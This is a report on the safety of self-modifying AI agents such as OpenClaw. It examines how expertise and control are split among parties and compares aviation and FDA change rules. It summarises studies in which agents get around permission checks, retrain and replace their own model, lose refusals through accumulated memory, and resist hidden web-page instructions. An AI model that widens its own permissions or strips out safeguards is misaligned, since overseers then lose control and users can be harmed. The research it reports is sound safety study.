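# Keeping self-modifying AI safe when developers have the expertise and users have the control

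## What it means for expertise and control to be split

A self-modifying agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as an email account or a command line, and can change the stored material that governs its later behaviour. The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram, and can send email, handle payments and delete files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) describes it as the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026.

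On 15 February 2026, less than three months after OpenClaw's first code appeared, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported that the project had 10,000 code changes from 600 contributors. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 220,000 running copies, but this counts only copies exposed to the internet, so the total is uncertain. Early in 2026, one of the project's maintainers warned that people who cannot use a command line could not use OpenClaw safely. Version 2.0, released in August, began as an effort to simplify installation, according to OpenClaw's announcement. Meta has since brought the design to a wider public. Its agent Muse has a personality file nearly identical to OpenClaw's and drew more than 500,000 users in its first week, in September 2026, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's AI agent Muse draws 500,000 users in a week* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Decoder.

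### Who wrote the agent, and who can change it

Several parties each write part of an OpenClaw agent. A company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI trains the large language model that does the reasoning. The OpenClaw project, now under a non-profit foundation, writes the agent software, which passes text to the model, carries out the actions the model selects and stores files between sessions. Other parts, called skills, are packages of instructions or code that give an agent new abilities, such as putting a new version of a website online. Some skills ship with the software. Strangers publish others, some of which are harmful, in a public catalogue called a registry, from which users or agents can install them. Users and agents also write their own skills.

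Much of what makes one agent different from another is stored in a folder of ordinary text files. OpenClaw's official guide to the folder, *Agent workspace*, lists AGENTS.md for operating instructions, SOUL.md for persona and boundaries, USER.md for the user's preferences, MEMORY.md for long-term memory, and a subfolder for skills. The software gives the main files to the model when a session starts, so one edited sentence can alter every later session. The user can edit them all from a settings page. A skill in this folder also overrides any skill of the same name that came with the software, so a user can replace a developer's procedure without changing the developer's code. Unless the user switches on a sandbox (an isolated area for running programs), the agent's tools can also reach files outside the folder.

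The agent edits the same files. OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md* tells it to update that file, its notes on tools or the relevant skill whenever it learns a lesson. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with "This file is yours to evolve" and asks the agent to tell the user about any change. The Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* reports that the several agents the lab runs install tools they need, fix bugs and write down what they learn.

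OpenClaw's *Self-learning* describes a more elaborate process for skills. After ten rounds of model activity in a conversation, the software starts a background review, in which the model rereads the conversation and may create or change a skill. Most reviews change nothing, but when one does, the change now takes effect immediately. In a June 2026 post, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the developers had argued that the user should see a draft first because a skill "changes future behavior". OpenClaw's version 2.0 release notes list the removal of "redundant" approval prompts, and the current manual page, also called *Skill Workshop*, gives automatic changes as the default. Users can still ask for drafts, but those who keep the default are letting the developers delegate approval to the agent.

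An agent's persistent state is everything it keeps between sessions and uses again. It consists of memory, instruction files, skills, settings and, in some systems, the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. OpenClaw's agents don't change the weights, but they can still change a great deal, since an agent can get better at its job without a new model, as Annie Wang (2026) observes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?*

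In this report, expertise means knowledge good enough to predict what a change will do to the agent's behaviour. An engineer who understands language models in general but cannot foresee what a new line in SOUL.md will do lacks expertise about that change. Control means the practical power to make, allow, block or undo a change. A user who clicks "allow" without reading still has control. The user is whoever runs the agent and can change it or let it change, usually without expert knowledge.

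AI companies that use AI to build new models face a different problem, because the people with the expertise also hold the control. Using AI in this way shades into recursive self-improvement, which Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* tries to distinguish from routine development.

### Four conditions for controlling anything

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a problem of control in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). She takes four conditions from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby that a controller must meet, whether it is a thermostat, a pilot or a government agency. It must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to observe the system's state, and have a model good enough to determine that state and estimate what each possible action would do.

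The practical power defined above is only the second of these conditions, and expertise is roughly the third. A user can therefore have every power over an agent and still not control it in Leveson's fuller sense. Her examples show what happens when a controller's model of the system is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software mistook a sensor signal for touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing the car deck doors were shut. Both controllers had a goal and the power to act, and each action was reasonable given the controller's model of the system.

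Two theorems support the last two conditions. Ashby and Roger Conant proved that regulating a system requires a model of it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) presents this result alongside a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about observation. Their theorem concerns a system's entropy, which measures the uncertainty about its state. Each bit of information that a controller gathers can lower the entropy by at most one bit more than the controller could without observing the system. A log of changes provides no such information if nobody reads it.

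Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2013) state the same four conditions, in slightly different words, for the management of nuclear plants. It is less settled whether Leveson's whole method carries over to AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves the question open, partly because developers specify AI systems through examples rather than step by step. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, but only to a simple arrangement during operation. They had not yet fully addressed AI systems that modify their own training process or architecture, or systems with no single controller. An OpenClaw installation plainly has no single controller. Still, asking which party lacks which condition relies on much less of the theory than a full hazard analysis would.

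The table does that for one OpenClaw installation. Its entries are inferences from how the software works. The inspector is a hypothetical outside expert, since OpenClaw does not require one.

| Party | Goal | Power to act | Model of the agent | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Partly: general rules for all users | Partly: can retrain or withdraw the model, cannot edit the user's files | Strong on the model, weak on this installation | Partly: text that reaches its servers |
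| Software developer | Partly: a release that suits most people | Partly: sets defaults and offers updates | Strong on the released version | Little beyond what users report |
| Skill author | Partly: one task | Little: can publish a new version | Strong on the skill, weak on the agents that load it | Almost none |
| Registry | Partly: a clean catalogue | Partly: can refuse or delist a skill | Weak: whatever scans and reviews turn up | Sees uploads, not use |
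| User | Yes: knows what the agent is for | Yes: can edit, install, undo and switch off | Usually weak | Every file on the machine, for those who know where to look |
| Inspector | Yes, given a standard to apply | Little: can withhold approval where someone requires it | Good in general, has to learn this copy | Good on the day of the inspection |
| Regulator | Yes: public safety | Over companies and markets, slowly | General | Incidents and reports |
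| Agent | Unstable: can rewrite the file that states its boundaries | Yes: edits files and skills directly | Partial and unverified | Reads its text files, seldom the code inside skills |

No row in the table meets every condition. The user comes closest but usually lacks the model. The agent is the strangest case, because it can alter its own goal condition and uses its power with little discrimination. Wang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested seldom rejected an update to memory, even a false one the researchers had planted.

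The partial knowledge in the fourth column may not add up to assurance that the whole agent is safe, even if the model developer vouches for the model, the software developer for the program and each author for a skill. Leveson argues that safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings, and that no one can establish it by examining a single valve in a chemical plant. A skill that deletes old files may be safe in an agent that asks before deleting, but dangerous in one whose instructions tell it not to bother the user with questions. The skill's author and the instructions' author made no mistake, but neither could have found the hazard alone.

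Leveson notes that delays also limit how well any controller can correct a disturbance, because sensors report only at intervals and commands take time to work. An OpenClaw background review normally starts after thirty seconds of inactivity. An inspector who came once a year would be correcting a system that had had a year to change.

### Why self-modification makes the split worse

The split does less damage with ordinary software. Everyone who installs version 12 of a word processor runs the same program, so the developers' knowledge of that version applies to every installation, and they can learn a good deal about the other copies by testing one.

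That stops being true once the agent starts editing itself. The developer knows the released version, but the user runs a version that exists nowhere else. If only twenty edits were possible, each either made or not, there would be 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible agents, and the developers would have tested one. Real edits are free text, so the actual number is far larger. Each edit may also look sensible when the agent makes it, but many small edits can gradually shift the agent's behaviour in a way that nobody authorised as a whole. This is called drift.

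OpenClaw offers some protection through rollback, which restores an earlier version of some or all of the persistent state. According to OpenClaw, the software saves a copy of a learned skill before every change. But it keeps only the ten newest copies of each skill, so the eleventh change deletes the original version.

To understand a particular agent, an expert would need to see its files. These hold the user's memories, contacts and habits, so users have good reason to follow OpenClaw's advice and keep the folder private, even though it contains the information an expert most needs.

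The user's understanding of the agent also goes out of date. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI systems, extends the model condition to people who supervise automation, who need a mental model of both the automatic controller and the process it controls. If SOUL.md has changed since a user last read it in March, that user is supervising the agent with an outdated model. By default, OpenClaw announces skill changes from its background reviews only in its own control panel, so a user who interacts with the agent only through Telegram isn't notified of them.

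Users can even move an agent's persistent state to another developer's software. Nous Research, which makes another agent called Hermes, offers a tool that imports an OpenClaw agent's personality file, memory and skills, along with the user's rules for approving commands. The imported agent then runs on one project's software with habits it learned on another's, and neither project is likely to have tested that combination.

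### What users know and developers do not

Handing all control to the developers would not solve this, because they lack some of the knowledge that users have. Wang and colleagues give an example, though they use it to illustrate an attack. They had an agent record in its memory, falsely, that its owner routinely refunded customers in batches. When a later message asked for the usual refunds, the agent issued them without asking for confirmation. The owner would immediately recognize the note as false, but an expert at the model developer or the OpenClaw project could not tell by reading it. For another shop the same note might be accurate, in which case an expert who deleted it would have broken a useful agent.

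Users know what they want the agent for, whom they trust, which mistakes they could live with and which would ruin them. Developers have to guess at all this, and make the same guess for every user. Some ways of keeping such agents safe give users expert knowledge, while others let an expert decide for them. The expert then also has to learn what the user knows, or the arrangement only replaces a decision-maker who lacks expertise with one who lacks the user's knowledge.

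Three older fields have dealt with a similar split, though never with a machine that edits its own instructions. One is general aviation, which is civil flying other than scheduled airline and similar commercial transport, much of it in privately owned light aircraft. Owners decide what happens to their aircraft but depend on qualified mechanics for sign-off, a recorded statement by an authorised person that a changed system is fit to use. The field can therefore show how outside expertise limits an owner's control and where owners get around those limits.

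High-reliability organisations run hazardous operations, such as flying from aircraft carriers, with far fewer serious accidents than their risks would suggest. We can learn from them how decisions reach the person who knows most, regardless of rank, and how much depends on safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that determine whether people report, discuss and correct hazards.

Polycentric governance is rule-making by several partly independent authorities that take account of one another. Research on it is relevant here because model developers, software projects, registries and regulators can each set rules for only part of an agent.

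## How a deployed agent changes itself and what its overseers can see

Any rule about how an agent changes itself has to apply at a point in the process where an overseer can notice what is happening. An overseer is anyone trying to keep the agent safe, whether its user, a developer or an outside inspector. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides the process into stages, which makes it easier to work out what each overseer could see.

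### One update, step by step

Chen and colleagues write the agent at time *t* as A<sub>t</sub> = (Θ<sub>t</sub>, M<sub>t</sub>, T<sub>t</sub>, W<sub>t</sub>). Θ stands for the model's weights and anything else stored on the model's side, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for workflow, which is how the steps of a job, and sometimes several agents, are arranged. One update turns A<sub>t</sub> into A<sub>t+1</sub>.

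Suppose a user asks an OpenClaw agent to put a new version of a website online, and the upload fails because the destination folder is write-protected. The cycle could then run like this:

1. The agent acts. It takes a goal, *g*, and whatever it observes of its surroundings, *o*, and produces a trace, τ, which is the record of what it did. Here it removes the write protection and uploads the site.
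2. It receives feedback, *f*. The site works, and the user thanks it.
3. It proposes changes. The trace and the feedback yield a set of candidates, Δ. One of them is a skill for publishing websites that starts by removing write protection.
4. It selects a candidate, δ*, or decides to change nothing. The choice depends on *û*, an estimate of how useful the change would be, and *c*, the evidence of safety and authorisation that the system demands before storing anything.
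5. It stores the change, perhaps after revising it, or else ignores or quarantines it. The agent is now A<sub>t+1</sub>.
6. It reuses the change. A month later the user asks for an update to a different site, whose folder a colleague has locked on purpose, and the skill unlocks it.

The user takes part in the first two steps and may notice the last. Under OpenClaw's default settings, the middle three happen in the background review. There, one model both proposes and selects the change, and no person has to supply any part of *c*.

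That default also determines whether the agent is self-evolving under a stricter definition. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only where a signal of success guides the changes, the changes last beyond the session, and the agent makes them without asking a person each time. If a user changes one setting so that OpenClaw only drafts changes to its skills, those changes no longer meet this definition, although the agent can still edit its memory freely.

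### How harmless material becomes unsafe

In the website example, unlocking the folder was the right thing to do, and the user was pleased. Chen and colleagues argue that legitimate material like this becomes unsafe when an update gives it more persistence, authority or scope than it had when it was valid. Here, the update turned a single action into a standing procedure and a fact about one folder into an instruction for all folders.

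They distinguish permission to store an item from "activation authority", which is permission for that item to influence later decisions. A user may want an agent to remember an email from a supplier without wanting the agent to treat a sentence in it as an order to pay. OpenClaw's text files don't enforce this distinction. The model receives memory and instructions as text in the same session, so any difference in authority depends on how the model interprets them.

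The selection step can miss the problem because success is easier to measure than permission. One success is evidence that a change is useful, but Chen and colleagues point out that it does not authorise wider use. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process as variation, selection and inheritance. Its example is two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps nothing. The other stores it as a skill, earns a high score for the task and uses the skill again. A model later trained on the second agent's work may inherit the shortcut. An evaluation that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations will keep favouring the second agent.

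Gong and colleagues add that an agent's experience can make it unsafe even without an attacker, when a summary of a successful strategy omits the conditions that made the strategy safe. In the website example, the skill would need to record that the user owned the folder and that nobody else relied on the lock, which the agent may never have known.

Such changes are also hard to undo. Deleting the publishing skill would not remove any notes the agent wrote in its memory while using it. A researcher can show that an agent is vulnerable by finding one working way to exploit it, but confirming that it has recovered requires checking every place where the bad change could influence it again. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing material derived from a bad change, or on testing agents after they resume changing themselves.

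### Five layers, some easier to see than others

How much an overseer can see depends on where the change sits. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a persistent agent into five layers:

- pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities
- post-training alignment, which sets defaults such as what the model refuses
- self-narrative, meaning a stored self-description such as SOUL.md
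- memory
- weight changes made after deployment

A person can read an agent's self-description, compare it with an earlier version and restore the old one. Memory is harder to oversee because a reader can see what the agent stored but not how strongly an entry will affect a later decision. People can judge changes to the weights only by testing how the model behaves.

Tallam combines these differences in a score called governance load, written *g* (unrelated to the goal in the update cycle):

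*g* = μ*c*(1 − *r*) / (*o* + ε)

Here μ is how often the layer changes, *c* is how strongly it affects what happens downstream (not the *c* of the update cycle), *r* is how easily someone can reverse a change, and *o* is how easily someone can observe it. All four run from 0 to 1. The constant ε, set at 0.05, stops the score from becoming infinite when a layer is almost invisible. A layer scores high if it changes often, has strong downstream effects, and is hard to reverse and observe.

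| Layer | μ | *c* | *r* | *o* | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weight changes after deployment | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description scores 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.02. Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61, and weights score 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20, or 0.90. The self-description changes most often but scores lowest, because people can read it and restore an earlier version.

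Tallam chose these figures to illustrate the argument rather than measuring them, and describes the formula as "not a calibrated benchmark". Equally plausible inputs can change the results considerably. The *o* of 1.00 for the self-description reflects how easy the file is to read, not whether anyone reads it. For a user who rarely opens SOUL.md, a value of 0.10 might be fairer, and the score would rise sevenfold to 0.17. In an ordinary OpenClaw installation the agent never changes the weights, so μ for that layer is zero and memory becomes the largest problem.

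The five layers also have no obvious place for skills, some of which contain code. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a Shanghai AI Laboratory report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed OpenClaw agents keeping what they had learned in six forms: the current context, new text files, logs, changed Python code, changed SOUL files and changed skills. An overseer who checks only the obvious files would miss several of these. Summaries can also carry instructions forward. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves*, reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries resembling jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's rules) in one training run. Models had written these summaries to continue long tasks after their context was reset.

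### Restoring the self-description

If the layers affect one another, restoring the most visible one may not restore the agent's behaviour. Tallam tested this with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The agent's original self-description called for careful, thorough answers that admitted uncertainty, and an edited version called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats.

The experiment had four conditions. The first, the control, used the original description and no memory. The second used the edited description and no memory. In the third, the agent had the edited description and built up memory while a simulated user repeatedly asked for speed and confidence. The fourth kept that memory but restored the original description.

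The agent then gave advice on five ambiguous tasks: rolling out a security patch with incomplete data, handling a suspicious payment, telling a customer about a possible data breach, approving a contract with a vague clause, and releasing a barely tested software fix. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several scales. The "Decisive style" score in the table measures how closely an answer matched the edited description.

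| Condition | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

Editing the agent's self-description and memory together raised its decisive-style score from 2.0 to 7.0. Restoring the original description lowered the score only to 5.4, so 3.4 points of the 5-point increase, or 68%, remained. Anyone who checked only the self-description would have seen the correct text and missed that the agent no longer behaved as it described.

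This was a very small test, with one model family and five tasks, and Tallam calls it preliminary. The memories came from a user who had explicitly asked for fast answers with few caveats, so the agent may have kept following those requests. Tallam did not test an agent that had the original description throughout and received the same requests, so it is unclear how much of the 0.68 came from the edited description and how much from the user's preferences. The result does show that memory can keep behaviour from returning to its starting point, whichever of the two changed it.

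Restoring SOUL.md alone may therefore achieve little for an OpenClaw user if MEMORY.md has changed in the meantime. Tallam recommends reviewing an agent as often as its deepest changing layer changes, and comparing its behaviour with a baseline over time to catch drift.

### An agent that retrained its own model

Weight changes are the hardest to see, and an agent may make them without anyone suggesting it. The evidence comes from *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company Irregular. Its researchers loaded two copies of an open-weights model, whose weights the operator can download and alter, from the same stored file. One copy ran a coding agent, and the other ran an application that the agent had to maintain.

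The application translated ordinary requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and it initially got 0% of the test queries right. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to all three, along with the application's code and tools for testing it.

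The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it (trained it further on new examples) and replaced the old version with the new one. This fixed a fault in the application, and future copies of the agent would also run on the new model.

Irregular found that whether an agent proposed fine-tuning depended strongly on the model's capabilities and its surroundings. Agents were more likely to propose it when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application itself. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

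The setup favoured this outcome, since no model could have known the invented language and the agent had everything it needed to teach a model the language. Retraining was a reasonable engineering solution, but someone who had approved training and deployment as separate activities had not necessarily approved an agent combining them to replace its own model.

The side effects could extend well beyond kelp. In further demonstrations, Irregular showed that an updated model could memorize sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source. It also showed that self-modification could remove a refusal the model had learned. Every service and agent using the shared model would inherit both changes, though a user of the application might notice only that its answers had improved.

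Lin and colleagues say that operators cannot roll back weight changes as precisely as text edits. An operator who saved the old weights could restore them all, but would lose the useful lessons along with the harmful ones.

### Safety loss without an attacker

Attackers can corrupt an agent's files, but ordinary use can also make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of this problem. It defines "misevolution" as self-improvement that leads to unintended or harmful results, and looks for it in models, memory, tools and workflows.

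A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and stored the strategies it learned as memories. In a separate test, its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% before this work to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

A second memory experiment covered 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers gave seven models a record of past actions and their ratings, then a new request. Several leading models chose the action with the best record in more than 60% of cases, even though it harmed the user or the business. Without the memories, none did. But the researchers wrote these memories by hand, so the experiment measures how models respond to a misleading record, not how often agents acquire one.

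In another experiment, a customer-service agent ran for 100 simulated rounds and was tested every ten. Its safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Self-training produced a more gradual decline over 200 steps. A monthly inspection might detect a gradual decline in time, but would probably miss a single bad lesson until the agent had acted on it many times.

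The results for tools and workflows were also poor. In 25 pairs of tasks, the first task gave agents a harmless reason to create a tool, and the second gave them a riskier occasion to use it, such as unpacking an archive that might overwrite system files. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Optimising a workflow for coding performance cut refusals of harmful requests from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow looked innocuous, as it generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step tended to favour more detailed answers, which could also be more dangerous.

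In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at why memory has this effect. They let agents built on seven models gather experience only from harmless tasks, on websites and in simulated households, without changing the models' weights. Every model then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. On one web-browsing test, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 23%.

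Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so the researchers checked whether length alone was responsible. They replaced the stored experience with an equal amount of extra detail in the instructions. In a version of the browsing test where agents kept learning as they worked, GPT-4o's rate was 37% at the start, 51% with experience and 38% with the added detail, so the content of the experience mattered. It was mostly examples of getting things done, with few lessons about when to stop. Giving the agent more examples at a time made it less safe, even though each example was harmless.

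Part of the increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined household cases that had changed from safe to unsafe. In 18% to 39% of them, depending on the model, the experience had mainly fixed formatting problems that previously stopped the agent from finishing. This makes the agent more dangerous, but not necessarily less inclined to refuse.

When the researchers also added experience from harmful tasks, examples of refusals kept the rate of harmful behavior down, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. This remedy is awkward for users, who will notice an agent refusing ordinary requests much sooner than one that has become too ready to act. The experiments ran for at most about 800 steps, and a personal agent in daily use could go well past that.

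### Why agents on Moltbook did not become less safe

The Shanghai report reached a different result on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read and post there for 48 hours and edit their own files. The agents ran on four models and started with SOUL files that set low, medium or high caution. Some agents rewrote these files extensively, while agents on weaker models hardly changed theirs. Agents that started with the most cautious file mostly left it unchanged.

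The researchers then tested one rewritten SOUL file, from a MiniMax-M2.1 agent that had started at the medium level, with all four models. The test used 30 web pages containing hidden or manipulative instructions, such as a demand for the agent's access key. None of the models did worse with the rewritten file. Failures went from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1, 11 to 10 for Qwen3-235B, 7 to 4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16 to 10 for Qwen3-32B.

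Differences between the models cannot explain why this result differs so much from the others. The same report repeated Shao and colleagues' memory experiment with 11 newer models, two of which were also in the Moltbook test. In the customer-service cases, a misleading record raised the share of unsafe answers from zero to 100% for MiniMax-M2.1 and from zero to 90% for Qwen3-235B. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields.

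The material the agents learned from is a more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues found that 34 of Moltbook's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness and 12 discussed attacks, and they suspect that people had heavily influenced the content. The agents were therefore reading warnings about the kind of trick the researchers later tested. In the memory experiment, by contrast, the record rewarded refunds and other shortcuts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that examples of completed tasks make agents less safe, while examples of refusals help.

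The tests also measured different skills. An agent could get better at resisting hidden instructions on a web page while getting worse at declining harmful requests or undeserved refunds. The Moltbook test counted only successful attacks, so an agent that had become suspicious of everything would have scored well. It also covered only the SOUL file and left out the memories, skills and code the agents had changed, because the researchers found these hard to test reproducibly. MiniMax-M2.1 improved by a single case.

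A better comparison would take agents straight from Moltbook, with all their changed files, and test them on both the refund cases and the hidden instructions. Another group could spend the same 48 hours on a forum that rewarded quick results. If how an agent changes depends on the content of its experience, two users could install the same OpenClaw release on the same day and have agents that change in opposite directions.

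## Which changes users may make on their own

Most users cannot predict what a change will do to their agent, but experts could sort common changes by risk and publish a list of those that anyone may make. Users would then only need to check whether a change is on the list, which takes much less knowledge than predicting its effects, and refer any other change to someone qualified.

The list is useful only if non-experts can tell which category a change belongs to and the category is a good indicator of how dangerous the change is. US aviation rules have relied on such a list for decades.

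### What an aircraft owner may do

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, defines preventive maintenance as "simple or minor preservation operations and the replacement of small standard parts" that involve no complex assembly. Part 43 of the aviation rules, the eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, has an appendix that lists 31 permitted jobs, which settles most questions about what counts as simple.

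Pilots may do these jobs on aircraft they own or operate, unless an airline or charter company uses the aircraft. Anyone with at least a private pilot certificate may then approve the aircraft to fly again. The list includes changing tyres, seat belts, batteries and spark plugs, and many of its items have exceptions:

| An owner may | An owner may not |
|---|---|
| Replace most hose connections | Replace hydraulic hose connections |
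| Make simple patches in fabric covering | Patch it where the job needs rib stitching or the removal of structural parts |
| Repaint the wings and tail | Repaint balanced control surfaces |
| Replace wheels | Replace wheels if someone has to recalculate weight and balance |
| Swap a radio that slides into the instrument panel | Swap a transponder or automatic flight controls |

These exceptions seem to depend more on what happens if a job goes wrong than on how hard it is. Connecting a hydraulic hose may take no more skill than connecting any other hose, but the brakes or landing gear may depend on it.

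Owners working alone may not make most alterations, which are changes that make an aircraft different from its approved design. An alteration is major if it might appreciably affect weight, balance, strength, performance, the engine, handling or anything else relevant to airworthiness. It is also major if it departs from accepted practice or needs more than elementary operations. Major alterations include changing the landing gear, fitting propeller blades of a new design and converting an engine to another grade of fuel. The rules define a minor alteration only as one that is not major. These definitions leave some cases unclear, and in the notice *Clarification of Major/Minor Repairs or Alterations Working Group* (1994), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced a group to clarify the distinction.

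Every job, even an owner's tyre change, needs an entry in the aircraft's maintenance record. The entry describes the work and gives the date and the approver's signature and certificate number. A minor alteration needs the same entry, but a mechanic or another authorised person must do or supervise the work. For a major alteration, that person must also complete FAA Form 337, give the owner a signed copy and send another to the FAA's aircraft registry within 48 hours of approval. The registry therefore has a record of how a particular aircraft differs from its original design, whereas no developer has a similar record for an OpenClaw agent.

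Applied strictly to agents, these rules would let users make few changes on their own. Nearly all the permitted jobs preserve an aircraft's existing condition, and Part 43 requires the work to leave the aircraft in a condition at least equal to its original or properly altered one. The closest equivalent for an agent would be restoring a damaged file from a backup, while teaching the agent a new routine would count as an alteration.

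Aircraft owners who use the list also differ from ordinary users because they have trained and qualified as pilots. Owners of one class of simple aircraft may do additional inspection and maintenance if they complete an approved course. A developer could similarly unlock riskier changes for users who have shown that they understand them.

Under aviation rules, a pilot can load a new database into the aircraft's electronics without the update counting as maintenance, provided the job needs no tools or disassembly. This exemption makes sense if new data leaves the equipment working as before. It would be dangerous to copy for an agent such as OpenClaw, because memory and instructions both reach the model as text, so new data can also change how the agent behaves.

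### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a method better suited to systems that are supposed to change. Manufacturers of AI medical devices normally need a new marketing submission for each significant change to a device, as the consultancy McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. A predetermined change control plan lets them get approval for a set of future changes along with the device. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

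According to the FDA's announcement in the Federal Register (2024), a plan describes the modifications the manufacturer intends to make, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them (the modification protocol), and their possible effects (the impact assessment).

Suppose a company sells a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans. Its plan might describe retraining the program on images from new models of scanner. The protocol might require the retrained version to find at least 94% of the tumours in a fixed set of 2,000 scans, without raising more false alarms than the old one. The impact assessment would consider who might be harmed if the program improved on new scanners but got worse on old ones. If a version passed, the company could release it without going back to the FDA. Teaching the program to find broken ribs would be outside the plan, so the company would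 have to use the ordinary route, which requires a new submission for a significant change.

The manufacturer writes the plan and makes the changes. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the FDA authorises those changes in advance as part of the initial marketing application. Doctors and patients gain no new authority, so the plan doesn't close the gap between expertise and control as the aviation list does. But the plan requires each change to perform well enough once made, as well as to be of an approved kind, whereas an aircraft owner may replace a battery simply because battery replacement is on the list.

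A developer such as the OpenClaw project could write a similar plan for users and their agents. The plan might let an agent store a new skill if the skill used only one folder, had no internet access and passed automatic tests on the user's computer. One test could include a folder that a colleague had locked on purpose. The agent from the earlier example, which learned to remove write protection before publishing a website, should fail this test.

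This plan would be harder to write than one for a medical device. The tumour company knows roughly what its next version will do, but no one at OpenClaw knows which skills an agent will write. The developer could therefore describe only the permitted kind of change and its limits, and would have to rely more on the tests.

A short set of tests reveals little about rare failures. If an agent passes all *n* independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Passing 50 tests is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, so an agent that did the same kind of task 100 times a day could fail about six times a day.

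### When owners build the whole aircraft

Two groups have taken much more authority than either list allows. The first is people who build their own aircraft. Most amateur-built aircraft are exempt from Part 43, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, studied them in *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012).

Amateurs must do more than half of the work of building the aircraft. An FAA inspector or an approved private inspector then reviews the builder's records and examines the finished aircraft. The builder usually has to complete 40 hours of test flights away from populated areas, then records in the logbook that testing is finished. When the NTSB did its study, nobody had to check the test results, and once testing was finished, anyone could maintain the aircraft, except for major changes.

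From 2001 to 2010, these aircraft had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents per flight hour as comparable factory-built aircraft, and about four times as many fatal ones. Engine failures accounted for 23.2% of their accidents, against 14.0% in the comparison group, and loss of control in flight for 23.1%, against 13.7%. Structural failures were uncommon. Engine failures often had small causes, such as a badly placed hose clamp that wore through an oil line on one aircraft. Even a job simple enough for owners to do can be dangerous when done badly. Loose or cross-threaded spark plugs led to two accidents in 2011, although replacing spark plugs is on the list of jobs that owners of factory-built aircraft may do.

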